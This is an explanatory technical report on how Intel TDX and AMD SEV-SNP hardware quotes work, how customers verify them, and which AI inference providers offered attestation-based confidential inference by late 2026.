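# Hardware quotes and chip identifiers in AI inference: what they prove and what they reveal

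## What is a hardware quote, and why would anyone want one from an AI service?

An AI service runs a model on a computer its users do not control. When a lawyer pastes a draft contract into the service, the text travels over an encrypted connection, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Whoever controls the server can then read, copy or keep the contract. The lawyer cannot inspect the server, so she has to rely on the provider's privacy policy and perhaps a clause in an agreement.

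A hardware quote gives her a different kind of evidence. It is a short record of what code a protected part of the server started with, and on what firmware (the low-level software that ships with the machine). The server signs this record with a key rooted in the processor's hardware, and anyone can check the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer. Intel and AMD make server processors that produce quotes, which AMD calls attestation reports. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) produce similar evidence about themselves. The quote, or the certificate behind it, often carries an identifier unique to one chip or one machine.

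### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Companies have long encrypted data on disk and on the network. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that this protection ends when the model processes a prompt, because the text then sits unencrypted in memory. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but their methods are far too slow for language models. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving models privately with standard server hardware, cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) write more generally in *Mind the Trust Gap* that existing privacy techniques either degrade the answers or run several orders of magnitude slower. In practice, then, some part of the system has to handle unencrypted text, and the aim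 is to make that part as small as possible.

Policies are a weak substitute for evidence, partly because they differ between providers and change over time. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had begun to keep business customers' data for 30 days if they used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to look for misuse without retaining any data. Courts can also override a policy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how a lawsuit by the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. And a provider can intend to follow its policy and still lose the data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether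 anyone used them. Somebody did, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts to many providers, cut off three of those providers.

### What goes into a quote

The protected part of the processor is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. It isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system and can prove what it is running. Cloud companies usually use a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical server into several virtual machines (VMs). A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, as with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The hypervisor can start and stop it but cannot read its memory.

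While the confidential VM starts up, the platform computes a cryptographic hash of what it loads, called the measurement. This is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the code changes. The measurement is useful only if the customer knows which value to expect, so the provider usually publishes the source code in a form that others can rebuild to get the same hash. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that if one party alone builds the program, the others cannot rule out that it inserted a leak. The provider has to repeat this process with every update, because each new version has a new measurement. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates among their unsolved problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

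The measurement then goes into the quote, which is digitally signed. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. To learn whose public key it is, the customer follows a chain of certificates. The first certificate ties the key to the hardware and is signed with another key, which has its own certificate. The chain continues this way up to the root certificate, which the manufacturer signed itself.

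A valid quote could still be a year old, so the customer sends a nonce (a fresh random value), which the software inside the TEE copies into the quote's 64-byte report data field before the quote is signed. The same field can hold the hash of a public key. This makes a quote practical for protecting prompts, because the customer can encrypt a prompt with that key, and only the measured code can read it if the private key never leaves the TEE.

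### Who gives evidence and who checks it

The standard names for the parties come from RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet protocols. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, here the AI server. The verifier examines that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by sending the prompt or holding it back. The manufacturer is an endorser, which vouches for the hardware. Someone, usually the software's author, supplies the reference values that the verifier compares with the measurements. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards organisation, points out that verification has no effect on security if the results only go into a log nobody reads.

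The RFC also describes two ways to arrange the check, which differ in what the customer receives. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and either verifies it or passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester first takes its evidence to a checking service, collects a signed attestation token, and presents the token to anyone who asks. A customer who accepts the token trusts the service that issued it and does not check the quote, and she may never see the quote or the chip identifier that came with it.

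Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a product that runs Cohere's models in confidential VMs, describes both ways of checking a quote. If the server has an AMD processor, a small proxy program on the customer's own machine sends the nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it against AMD's certificates. If the server has an Intel processor, a service that Intel operates, called Intel Trust Authority, checks the quote and issues a token that lasts a few minutes, and the proxy checks Intel's signature on the token. So two customers of the same product can have quite different grounds for trusting it, depending on which processor the server has. Intel also offers quotes for its own service, which show what code issued the token. These help against a rogue operator of the service, but the customer then relies on Intel's hardware for both the server and the check on it.

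### The path of one request

Cohere's design is a convenient one to follow from end to end.

1. Before any prompt exists, the confidential VM boots and the platform measures its firmware, its operating system kernel and the software that will run the model. The GPU starts in its confidential-computing mode with measurements of its own. The VM generates a key pair. From here on, both the processor and the GPU can produce evidence.
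2. The customer's proxy asks for that evidence and checks it, or checks the token. If anything fails to match, the proxy refuses the connection and the prompt never leaves the customer's machine.
3. The proxy encrypts the prompt to the VM's public key and sends it to a gateway, here a load balancer that spreads requests over many servers. The gateway forwards text it cannot read. It offers no evidence about itself, and for the secrecy of the prompt it does not need to.
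4. The VM decrypts the prompt and passes it to the GPU. A quote from the processor says little about this step, which is why the GPU needs evidence too.
5. The answer returns to the VM, which encrypts it for the customer. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every response, so an application can check again before it uses the answer.

The gateway deserves more suspicion than step 3 suggests, because it handles whatever travels outside the encryption. Miller reports a case at Venice, a service that resells access to models in TEEs. The customer's key for encrypting the answer travelled in an unprotected header, and Venice's server rewrote that header on every request. An insider could have substituted a different key and read the answers, and no quote from the machine behind the gateway would have shown it.

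Step 4 also depends on the hardware. The Trusted Computing Group describes newer accelerators that support an encrypted link ending inside the confidential VM, so the host's operating system can't see the traffic. If an accelerator lacks these features, engineers can attach it to the processor's TEE as an extension, but the data then travels to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this arrangement "is not airtight".

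### Which attackers the design is meant to stop

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who completely controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage. The attacker could be an intruder or the cloud company's own administrator. Intel and AMD designed TDX and SEV-SNP for the same situation, a hostile operating system or hypervisor. Neither guarantees that the service stays up, since whoever runs the host can always switch the VM off. Protection against leakage is less clear-cut, and Trusted Computing Group warns that a malicious host can still infer things about a TEE from side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing.

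Vendors promise little protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Memory encryption defeats some physical attacks, but Intel and AMD put most of them outside their threat models, and researchers have used such attacks to extract signing keys. This matters for an AI service because the customer often wants to shut out the operator, and the operator, or a data centre it hires, controls physical access to the servers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the design paper, says that methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were still immature, so Anthropic planned for the time being to rely on its compute providers to secure both the building and the hypervisor. That plan requires much more trust than the paper's threat model allows.

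The customer still has to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that watch for abuse, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

### Which AI services offered evidence in late 2026

Among companies that sell their own models to businesses, Cohere seems to have gone furthest. It launched its encrypted product in September 2026 and gives customers the raw processor evidence on AMD machines, but not Intel ones. Even on AMD machines, customers rely on an NVIDIA-run service to compare the GPU's measurements with the approved values.

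Several smaller providers use TEEs as their selling point. Tinfoil runs models on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and lets users verify the set-up in their browser. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises signed receipts. Miller describes volunteer auditors who retrieve the underlying evidence from Phala, NEAR AI and Venice and compare it with the published code. Phala and NEAR AI nevertheless had security failures in November 2026. Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter cut off, and its breached server turned out to be running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI the TEE worked as intended, but an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in the model-serving software inside it. Matching a measurement to the published code doesn't rule out such flaws, because the published code can contain them.

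In consumer products, the app usually does the checking, and the user never handles a quote. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, the phone or laptop encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log of software releases, according to Apple. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses attested TLS, which builds the check into the set-up of the encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Private Processing among the systems vulnerable to redirection to another machine. Google's Private AI Compute is also TEE-based, but *OpenPcc* rates its assurances as difficult to verify.

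In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, Ansari (2026) found that Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses both rent out TEE infrastructure, but that neither exposes it through the interface customers use to call a hosted model. A customer who wants a quote from either has to rent a confidential VM and run a model in it herself. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions, since the technology exists.

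The same survey reports that Anthropic and OpenAI "do not document confidential inference". Ansari was looking for product features in vendor documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026, so this finding is compatible with a June 2025 paper with Anthropic's name on it that describes a design for such a system. In the accompanying post, Anthropic calls the work early and says it is "too soon to forecast" what features might come of it. The design, as sketched, would not have given customers a quote, because the evidence goes to a keyserver, which releases decryption keys only to machines that pass, although Anthropic was also exploring keyservers that other parties would run. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that business customers' data would be stored in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). That covers stored data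 but does not establish which machine handles the prompt.

The survey is now out of date on OpenAI. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", and that the company has set no date for general release. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 reports whether those customers receive the quote itself or only the result of someone else's check of it.

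The Trusted Computing Group holds that checking a serial number reassures customers that the machine they were promised is running their workload. For that, a customer has to establish that the hardware behind the quote is genuine, then identify the chip, and then work out what follows from knowing which chip it is.

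## How do Intel and AMD processors produce a quote?

Something outside a confidential VM has to measure it and sign the quote, because a customer has no reason to trust a key that the VM's own software controls. The machine's owner must not be able to interfere with this process. Intel uses small protected programs on the main processor to sign the quote, whereas AMD uses a separate processor on the same chip.

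### From report to quote on an Intel machine

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain. The TDX module, a piece of Intel software that runs in its own processor mode, stands between the trust domain and the hypervisor and takes the measurements. The signing happens in enclaves, an older kind of TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. Intel introduced enclaves with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). According to Intel's enabling guide for TDX, TDX attestation builds on SGX attestation, so a TDX server needs SGX switched on even if no customer runs an enclave.

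Intel (2023) sets out the procedure in the specification for its quote libraries:

1. Software in the trust domain requests a quote and supplies the 64 bytes of report data.
2. The TDX module gathers the VM's measurements and puts the report data next to them. A processor instruction called SEAMREPORT adds a measurement of the TDX module itself and computes a message authentication code (MAC) over the report. A MAC is a short tag that depends on both the data and a secret key, and here the processor holds the key.
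3. The trust domain sends the report to a quote generation service on the same machine, which passes it to the Quoting Enclave.
4. The Quoting Enclave runs another instruction, EVERIFYREPORT2, to check the MAC. If the MAC is correct, the report came from this machine and nobody has altered it since.
5. The Quoting Enclave signs the report with its attestation key. The signed report is the quote, and the trust domain can send it to the customer.

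To check the MAC, the customer would need the secret key, and anyone with that key could forge reports. The Quoting Enclave therefore replaces the MAC, which can only be checked on the machine that produced it, with a signature that anyone can check using a public key.

Enclaves cannot run inside a trust domain, so the report has to leave the trust domain in step 3. The operator supplies both the quote generation service and the channel to it, and can therefore block or delay quotes. However, any change to the report would invalidate the MAC, and any change to the finished quote would invalidate the signature.

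### The second enclave and the PCK

The Quoting Enclave generated the attestation key on the machine during set-up, as an ordinary 256-bit key pair on P-256, a standard elliptic curve. Anyone can generate such a pair, so nothing yet connects the key to Intel. A second enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), supplies that connection.

The Quoting Enclave first produces a report containing its own measurement, the identity of whoever signed its code, and a hash of the new public key. The processor adds a MAC that only the PCE on the same machine can check. The PCE checks the MAC and compares the hash with the public key it has received. It then derives the private half of the PCK, the key that Intel certifies, and uses it to sign the report. The chain runs from Intel's root certificate through an intermediate certificate to the PCK certificate, then to the Quoting Enclave's report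 with the hash of the attestation key, and finally to the quote.

One enclave could in principle do both jobs. Splitting them keeps the PCK out of everyday work, because the PCE uses it only to certify other enclaves while the Quoting Enclave handles every report from every VM. It also lets Intel replace the Quoting Enclave without changing the PCK, which belongs to the hardware. Other organisations can supply a Quoting Enclave too, but Intel (2024) notes in a developer guide that trust in the quotes is then no longer rooted in Intel. A customer therefore has to check both which Quoting Enclave signed her quote and whether a genuine PCK certified that enclave.

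The PCE obtains the PCK with an instruction called EGETKEY, which computes keys from secrets that the processor holds. In schematic form:

`PCK = f(platform secret, hardware patch level, signer of the PCE, version of the PCE)`

Changing any of these inputs produces a different key. Only the PCE can derive the PCK, because another developer's enclave would have a different signer.

The patch level consists of security version numbers. Intel raises a component's number when an update matters for security, and can leave it unchanged when an update only adds features. A machine can derive the PCK for its own patch level or a lower one, but not a higher one. A PCK signature therefore shows that the machine had at least the patches that the certificate lists. A fully patched server can still present an older certificate and appear less patched than it is.

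### How Intel certifies a key it did not install

On early single-processor SGX machines, the "platform secret" in the formula was a hardware key unique to the chip. On servers with several processors, the processors need to share their keys, and these platform keys don't exist until someone assembles the server, according to Intel's guide to attestation on such machines. The server's firmware stores a copy for each processor, encrypted with that processor's own hardware key. The PCK derives from the shared keys.

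Intel does not have those keys, because the server generated them itself, so the operator has to register the machine. The firmware prepares a platform manifest, which describes all the processors and contains the shared keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them. The service checks that the processors are genuine. It also has the PCE's identity, so according to Intel's description, it can calculate the PCK's public half and issue the certificate. The enabling guide requires registration even for a server with one processor. The operator has to register again after adding or swapping a processor, after a factory reset of the SGX keys, and after some security updates.

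If the operator registers a server directly, Intel stores the shared keys in encrypted form. With the indirect method, Intel discards them as soon as it has derived the PCK, according to Intel's documentation for its certificate service. A flag in the certificate called CachedKeys records which method was used. Anyone who can decrypt the stored keys can recompute the PCK and use it to certify their own attestation key. Customers of a directly registered server therefore rely on Intel to protect the stored keys, as well as on its chip design.

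### What a TDX quote contains

Version 4 of the quote format has a 48-byte header, a 584-byte body and a signature section of variable length. These are the main fields after the header:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 | Security version numbers of the TDX module and other components |
| MRSEAM | 48 | Hash of the TDX module |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 | VM settings, including the debug flag |
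| MRTD | 48 | Hash of the VM's initial contents |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | 48 each | Labels for the VM's configuration and owner |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 each | Measurements that software adds after the VM has started |
| REPORTDATA | 64 | Nonce, key hash or other data from inside the VM |
| Quote signature | 64 | Signature over the header and body with the attestation key |
| Attestation key | 64 | Public half of that key |
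| Quoting Enclave report | 384 | Identity of the enclave and hash of the attestation key |
| Signature on that report | 64 | Signature with the PCK |
| PCK certificate chain | Variable | PCK, intermediate and root certificates |

MRTD alone can be a poor description of what is running, because it covers only the memory that the VM started with, and the firmware in that memory may then load an operating system from disk. The four runtime registers hold measurements made after the VM starts. By convention, the VM's firmware writes to RTMR0 and RTMR1, which include the measurement of the operating system's kernel, while the operating system and later software use RTMR2 and RTMR3.

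Software cannot set a runtime register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

`new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement)`

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so a malicious program cannot remove its own entry after it has started. But it will have no entry if the software that loaded it did not measure it. The registers are therefore only as reliable as the code that MRTD covers and each program that loaded the next. In an AI service, a register reflects the model's weights only if the program that loads them also measures them.

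The debug flag is the lowest bit of TDATTRIBUTES. When it is set to 1, the hypervisor, and therefore the operator, can read the VM's private memory and processor state. The quote still has a valid signature. Intel treats a trust domain as untrusted if any of the lowest eight bits is set, but the customer's software has to check them.

The name MROWNER could also mislead a reader, since the field is a label for the owner of the VM, not the owner of the machine. The VM's creator picks the value.

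The Quoting Enclave's report has a 64-byte report data field. The first half holds a SHA-256 hash computed over the attestation key and optional authentication data, and the second half is zeros. Intel suggests that the optional data could indicate a customer, a network or a geography. The PCK signature covers this data, but the Quoting Enclave chooses it, so it is no more trustworthy than that enclave's code and set-up. The PCE may also have signed the report long before the quote was produced, so the version numbers in the report can be older than those of the enclave now running.

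The header contains a 16-byte platform identifier that is the same in every quote a given Quoting Enclave produces on a given machine. The certificate chain also identifies the platform, through the PPID. Neither the header nor the body contains a time, so the nonce is important for showing that a quote is fresh.

Version 5 of the format covers newer releases of the TDX module, which the operator can update while VMs are running. Its body can be 648 bytes long, with two extra fields. One gives the current security version numbers, in addition to those at launch, and the other holds the measurement of a special VM that handles migration to another machine. Both versions reserve a code for attestation keys on a larger curve, P-384, but Intel's libraries did not yet support it in December 2023.

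### From request to report on an AMD machine

AMD's server chips contain a small secure processor alongside the cores that run customers' software. Glaze (2024), in a draft standard for publishing AMD reference values, describes it as specialised hardware that runs only AMD-signed firmware. That firmware launches each confidential VM, measures it and signs its attestation reports. The steps come from AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025):

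1. The hypervisor hands over the VM's initial memory piece by piece. The secure processor encrypts each piece and adds it to a running hash, which becomes the measurement when the launch is complete.
2. During the launch, the secure processor places four communication keys in a special page of the VM's memory. The hypervisor cannot read them because the VM's own memory key encrypts the page.
3. When the VM wants a report, it writes a request containing the report data and encrypts it with one of these keys. It gives the encrypted request to the hypervisor, which forwards it.
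4. The secure processor decrypts the request and fills in the report with the stored measurement, the VM's policy, the firmware versions and the report data. It signs the report with the VCEK.
5. The secure processor encrypts the reply, and the hypervisor carries it back to the VM.

On Linux, a program in the VM can start this exchange with a single call, SNP_GET_REPORT, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation. The exchange uses no intermediate report with a MAC and no separate attestation key that another key has to certify.

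The hypervisor again carries the messages, and if it alters one, the decryption fails. Each message includes a sequence number, so the secure processor rejects later messages if the hypervisor has dropped or replayed one. The operator can still withhold reports, or use AMD's MaskChipKey setting to make the firmware fill the signature field with zeros.

Since an October 2024 revision, the hypervisor can also request a report about a VM on its own behalf. The firmware then sets the report data to zero and marks the report as requested by the host. Without these precautions, an operator could put a customer's nonce into the report and pass it off as the VM's answer.

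### How the VCEK depends on the firmware

The VCEK has two inputs:

`VCEK = f(chip secret, firmware version)`

The firmware version here is an 8-byte value made up of security version numbers, like Intel's. It has separate numbers for the boot loader, the secure processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode, plus a fifth on the AMD chips code-named Turin.

A chip can compute the VCEK for its current firmware or any earlier version, but not for a later one. This restriction prevents an attacker from exploiting a known bug in old firmware and then signing as though the chip had the fix. A chain of one-way hashes is a simple way to get this property. Suppose there were only one version number, and the secret for each version were the hash of the secret for the next. A chip with version 7 could hash its secret to get the one for version 6, but it would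 have to reverse the hash to get the one for version 8.

The operator chooses which of the available versions the chip signs with. AMD says this is because an operator may want to install a fix immediately but keep using the old key until customers have certificates for the new one. An operator can also try new firmware and go back if it causes trouble. The chip does not sign with the new key until the operator commits to the new firmware.

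The report therefore has four version fields, for the firmware now running, the version that the signing key belongs to (REPORTED_TCB), the version that the operator has committed to, and the version at the VM's launch. The signature is evidence only for REPORTED_TCB. An attacker who has taken control of old, flawed firmware has that version's key and can write anything in the other three fields, so a cautious customer relies on REPORTED_TCB.

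### AMD's certificates

AMD issues a certificate for each VCEK, and AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the certificate chain behind it. An intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, signs the VCEK certificate, and the AMD Root Key signs the SEV Key's certificate. Both are 4,096-bit RSA keys, whereas the VCEK is an elliptic-curve key on P-384. Each product line has its own root and intermediate keys, except that the Siena chips share theirs with Genoa. The root and intermediate certificates last 25 years, and the VCEK certificate lasts seven. The VCEK certificate lists the chip's hardware identifier and the firmware version numbers that the key belongs to.

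AMD generates these certificates on request and does not store them. It also lets operators download certificates for firmware it has not yet released, so that they can update without waiting. To do this, AMD has to calculate the public half of a key that the chip itself cannot yet derive, so it must keep secret material for every chip or be able to regenerate it. This is similar to Intel's position with a directly registered server, except that AMD cannot discard the material after issuing the first certificate, because it may need it for the next request.

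A cloud company can load a key that AMD issues for the company's whole fleet and use it instead of the VCEK. A field in the report shows which kind of key signed the report.

### What an AMD report contains

An AMD report is 1,184 bytes long, and the signature covers the first 672. These are the main fields:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| POLICY | 8 | Rules for the VM, including whether the host may debug it |
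| CURRENT_TCB, REPORTED_TCB, COMMITTED_TCB, LAUNCH_TCB | 8 each | The four firmware versions |
| PLATFORM_INFO | 8 | Machine settings that affect security |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 | Nonce, key hash or other data from inside the VM |
| MEASUREMENT | 48 | Hash of the VM at launch |
| HOST_DATA | 32 | Data that the hypervisor supplied at launch |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST | 48 | Hash of a key belonging to the VM's owner |
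| REPORT_ID | 32 | Identifier of this VM, constant for its lifetime |
| CHIP_ID | 64 | Identifier of the processor, or zeros if the operator hides it |
| SIGNATURE | 512 | Signature with the VCEK or the cloud company's key |

The signature field is mostly padding. A P-384 signature consists of two 48-byte numbers. AMD stores each in a 72-byte slot and reserves the rest of the field.

AMD's report has no equivalent of Intel's runtime registers. MEASUREMENT is final once the VM has launched, and the report has no separate field for what the VM loads from disk later. The developer can make the launch measurement cover more, for example by including the kernel or its hash in the initial memory. Alternatively, trusted software in the VM can measure what it loads and put a hash of the results in the report data, a 64-byte field that must also cover the nonce and the public key. Hashing all of them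 together makes them fit, but the customer then needs the individual values to repeat the calculation.

Bit 19 of POLICY is the debug flag. If it allows debugging, the hypervisor can use a firmware command to decrypt the VM's memory. The VM's owner sets the policy at launch, but an operator who launches the VM for a customer can also set it. Nobody can change it afterwards. As with Intel, a VM that allows debugging still gets a report with a valid signature.

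AMD goes further than a label like MROWNER by letting the owner have the VM checked at launch. The owner can sign a small file, the identity block, which states the expected measurement and policy. The firmware checks the signature and compares these values with the VM it is about to start. The report then includes a hash of the owner's public key, so a customer who recognises that key knows its holder approved this VM.

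The AMD report identifies AMD's own firmware only by version numbers, while a TDX quote includes a hash of the TDX module. A TDX quote also usually includes its PCK certificates, but the AMD report contains no certificate. The customer has to get the VCEK certificate from AMD or the operator, and the source does not matter because AMD signs the certificate.

The format is still changing. *crypto/ccp*, a Linux patch from June 2026, supports a command from a later revision of AMD's specification. The command lets an operator trigger the fix for a specific vulnerability and see which fixes the firmware has verified. This provides more detail than a version number.

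### What each design exposes

Intel's Quoting Enclave is software that runs on the main processor, alongside the operator's programs. While it runs, its private attestation key is stored, encrypted, in the server's ordinary memory. An attacker who defeats SGX's protection, through a side channel or by tampering with the memory modules, may be able to extract this key even if TDX itself has no flaw. TDX customers therefore depend on the security of both SGX and TDX. A stolen key would also affect more than the VMs on that server, because it can sign any quote, including one for a VM that never ran.

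AMD's signing key doesn't need to enter that memory, so an attack on memory encryption doesn't expose it in the same way. But the channel between the VM and the secure processor still relies on encrypted memory, because the VM's communication keys are stored there. An attacker who read those keys could request a genuine report containing data they chose, such as the hash of their own public key. A customer who checked the report would see the right measurement and then encrypt her prompt with the attacker's public key. This attack works only for the VM whose keys leaked, so the failure is narrower than losing an attestation key.

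The greater risk in AMD's design is that so much depends on the secure processor's firmware, which launches the VM, measures it, installs its memory key and signs the report. A serious bug there could undermine all of this at once. Intel divides the work between the TDX module, which protects and measures VMs, and the enclaves, which sign quotes. A bug confined to the Quoting Enclave could let an attacker forge quotes but would not expose the VMs' memory.

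Updates can repair some of these failures. If the Quoting Enclave has a bug, Intel can release a new version that generates a new attestation key for the PCE to certify. AMD can respond to a firmware bug with an update that moves the chip to a VCEK the old firmware could not compute. Neither remedy works against someone who has extracted the underlying secret, since they can derive the new keys too. An Intel operator can reset the shared platform keys and register the server again, although an attacker who also has a processor's hardware key could decrypt the replacements. An AMD operator has no equivalent keys to reset, because the VCEK depends only on the chip's secret and the firmware version.

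## How is a raw quote checked against the manufacturer's certificates?

Anyone who receives a raw quote can check it. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, whoever checks the quote also chooses which checks to run. Two careful customers can therefore examine the same quote and disagree about whether to send a prompt.

Besides the quote, the client software needs the manufacturer's root certificate and the expected measurements. For Intel hardware it also needs what Intel calls collateral: revocation lists, the identity of the approved Quoting Enclave and current patch data. Intel forbids production systems from requesting new collateral for each quote, so operators run caches. Intel signs the collateral, so a client can get it from an untrusted cache. Such a cache could still supply old copies, but each item expires, currently 30 days after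 download. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* contrasts this with an older Intel scheme that depended on Intel's online service while the application ran.

### The procedure

1. Check the quote's signature. For an Intel quote the client uses the attestation key that came with it, and for an AMD report it uses the VCEK from AMD's certificate. This stops anyone who handles the quote on the way, such as the operator's gateway, from changing a measurement or clearing the debug flag. It does not stop someone from inventing a quote and signing it with a key of their own.
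2. Follow the certificates up to the root. On Intel hardware, this chain runs from the attestation key through the Quoting Enclave's report and the PCK certificate to Intel's root. The client must get the root certificate independently, from the manufacturer or inside a verification library, because an attacker can easily build a whole chain with a fake "Intel" root at the top. The client also compares the Quoting Enclave's signer, product number and version with the identity Intel publishes. Otherwise, the owner of a genuine Intel server could write a Quoting Enclave that signs anything and get the server's PCE to certify it.
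3. Consult the revocation lists. Intel has one for each of the two intermediate authorities that issue PCK certificates. This stops an attacker from using a key that the manufacturer knows to be compromised, but it doesn't help with a theft that nobody has reported.
4. Compare the security version numbers with the manufacturer's current patch data. This stops an operator from keeping old firmware with a known hole and using the hole to read the VM's memory.
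5. Reject debug mode. An operator could start exactly the right code, with the right measurement, and then read the prompts through the debugging interface.
6. Match the nonce. This stops an operator from recording a good quote, replacing the software and presenting the old quote. If the report data also covers a public key, the client recomputes the hash with the key it received, which stops a gateway from substituting its own.
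7. Compare the measurements with published reference values. Genuine, fully patched hardware will sign a quote for any program, including a version of the service that copies every prompt.

The GPU's evidence needs a separate check. A quote forged with a key stolen from a real chip passes all seven steps until the manufacturer learns of the theft.

Skipping one check can make the others ineffective. In January 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-22696 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described such a gap in dcap-qvl, Phala's library for checking Intel quotes. The library downloaded the Quoting Enclave's published identity but did not check Intel's signature on it or enforce the required checks on the enclave's report. An attacker could use false identity data to get their own Quoting Enclave approved, and the library would then accept any quote that enclave signed. The flaw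 scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and Phala fixed it in version 0.3.9.

### Google's tutorial for a TDX machine

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a 2026 tutorial, takes a user through most of this procedure. The user rents a TDX confidential VM, logs in and generates a random 64-byte challenge. A program called attest puts the challenge into the report data field, requests a quote and saves it to a file.

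A second program, `check`, then verifies the file. The user sets options that make it download collateral from Intel, consult the revocation lists and compare the report data with the challenge. If all of this succeeds, the program reports that it has verified the quote. The user then knows that genuine Intel hardware produced the quote after she chose the challenge, but not whether the VM started with the right firmware.

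The tutorial does this with a third program, gcetcbendorsement. It reads MRTD, the hash of the VM's initial contents, from the quote and uses it to find Google's launch endorsement in Google's public storage. The endorsement is a signed list of the measurements Google expects for that firmware release. The program downloads Google's root certificate, checks the signature on the endorsement and compares the quote's MRTD with the endorsed measurement. The final exercise, which concerns location and ownership, is to look up the host in a Google registry.

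The user runs all these programs inside the VM she is testing, a setup Google says is for demonstration. A compromised VM could print the success message even if the quote were invalid, so a real client would choose the challenge and verify the quote on its own computer. An AI service would also have to make room in the report data for the hash of its encryption key, because the tutorial's challenge fills all 64 bytes.

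A bigger limitation is that the endorsement covers only the firmware. The tutorial's commands give no expected values for the four runtime registers, which hold the measurements of the operating system and later software, including the software that handles prompts in an AI service.

### What "up to date" means

Step 4 is the most complicated on an Intel machine. Intel describes the comparison in the documentation for its certificate service. The client uses the processor type code in the PCK certificate to find the right patch data, which is a sorted list of patch levels. Each level has 16 security version numbers for the platform's components, one for the PCE and, for TDX, 16 more to compare with those in the quote. The client works down the list until it finds a level where each of the machine's numbers equals or exceeds the level's, and that level's label becomes the machine's status.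 Newer TDX modules need a further comparison with a list of their own.

Intel's sample data contain two levels that differ only in the minimum PCE version, which is 11 for UpToDate and 5 for OutOfDate. A machine with version 10 therefore gets OutOfDate, even if all its other numbers are high enough. A machine with version 4 matches neither level, and Intel classes it as unsupported.

Intel's *Platform TCB* defines the labels as follows:

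| Status | Patches | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Current | Nothing; no known security advisory applies |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Current | Changes to the software inside the TEE |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Current | Changes to hardware settings |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Current | Both of these changes |
| OutOfDate | Missing | Patches |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | Missing | Patches and changes to hardware settings |

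An AMD report contains version numbers but no such label, so the client sets its own minimum for REPORTED_TCB.

The simplest policy is to accept only the UpToDate status. But Intel warns that other statuses are fairly common just after a round of patches, because a cloud company needs time to update all its servers, and a strict client would lose its service in the meantime. Intel therefore gives sample policies that set an earliest acceptable patch date, allow a grace period, or accept and refuse particular security advisories. The sample grace period is seven months, which seems long for a service that handles confidential prompts, since the client would be accepting machines with publicly known holes. The client also can't tell from the SWHardeningNeeded status whether the software in the VM already contains the necessary changes. In its security review of TDX 1.5, Google leaves the decision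 to the customer, who can trust an environment only after attesting it and confirming that it meets her own policy.

The label also depends on which edition of the patch data the client requests. Intel commonly releases the "early" edition on the day it discloses a vulnerability and the "standard" edition 12 months later. A client that doesn't specify an edition gets the standard one. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the company disclosed several TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, and the fixes become part of the standard edition on 10 February 2027. So in December 2026, a server with the previous round of fixes but not these can still count as UpToDate for a client with default settings, although the early edition would show it as OutOfDate.

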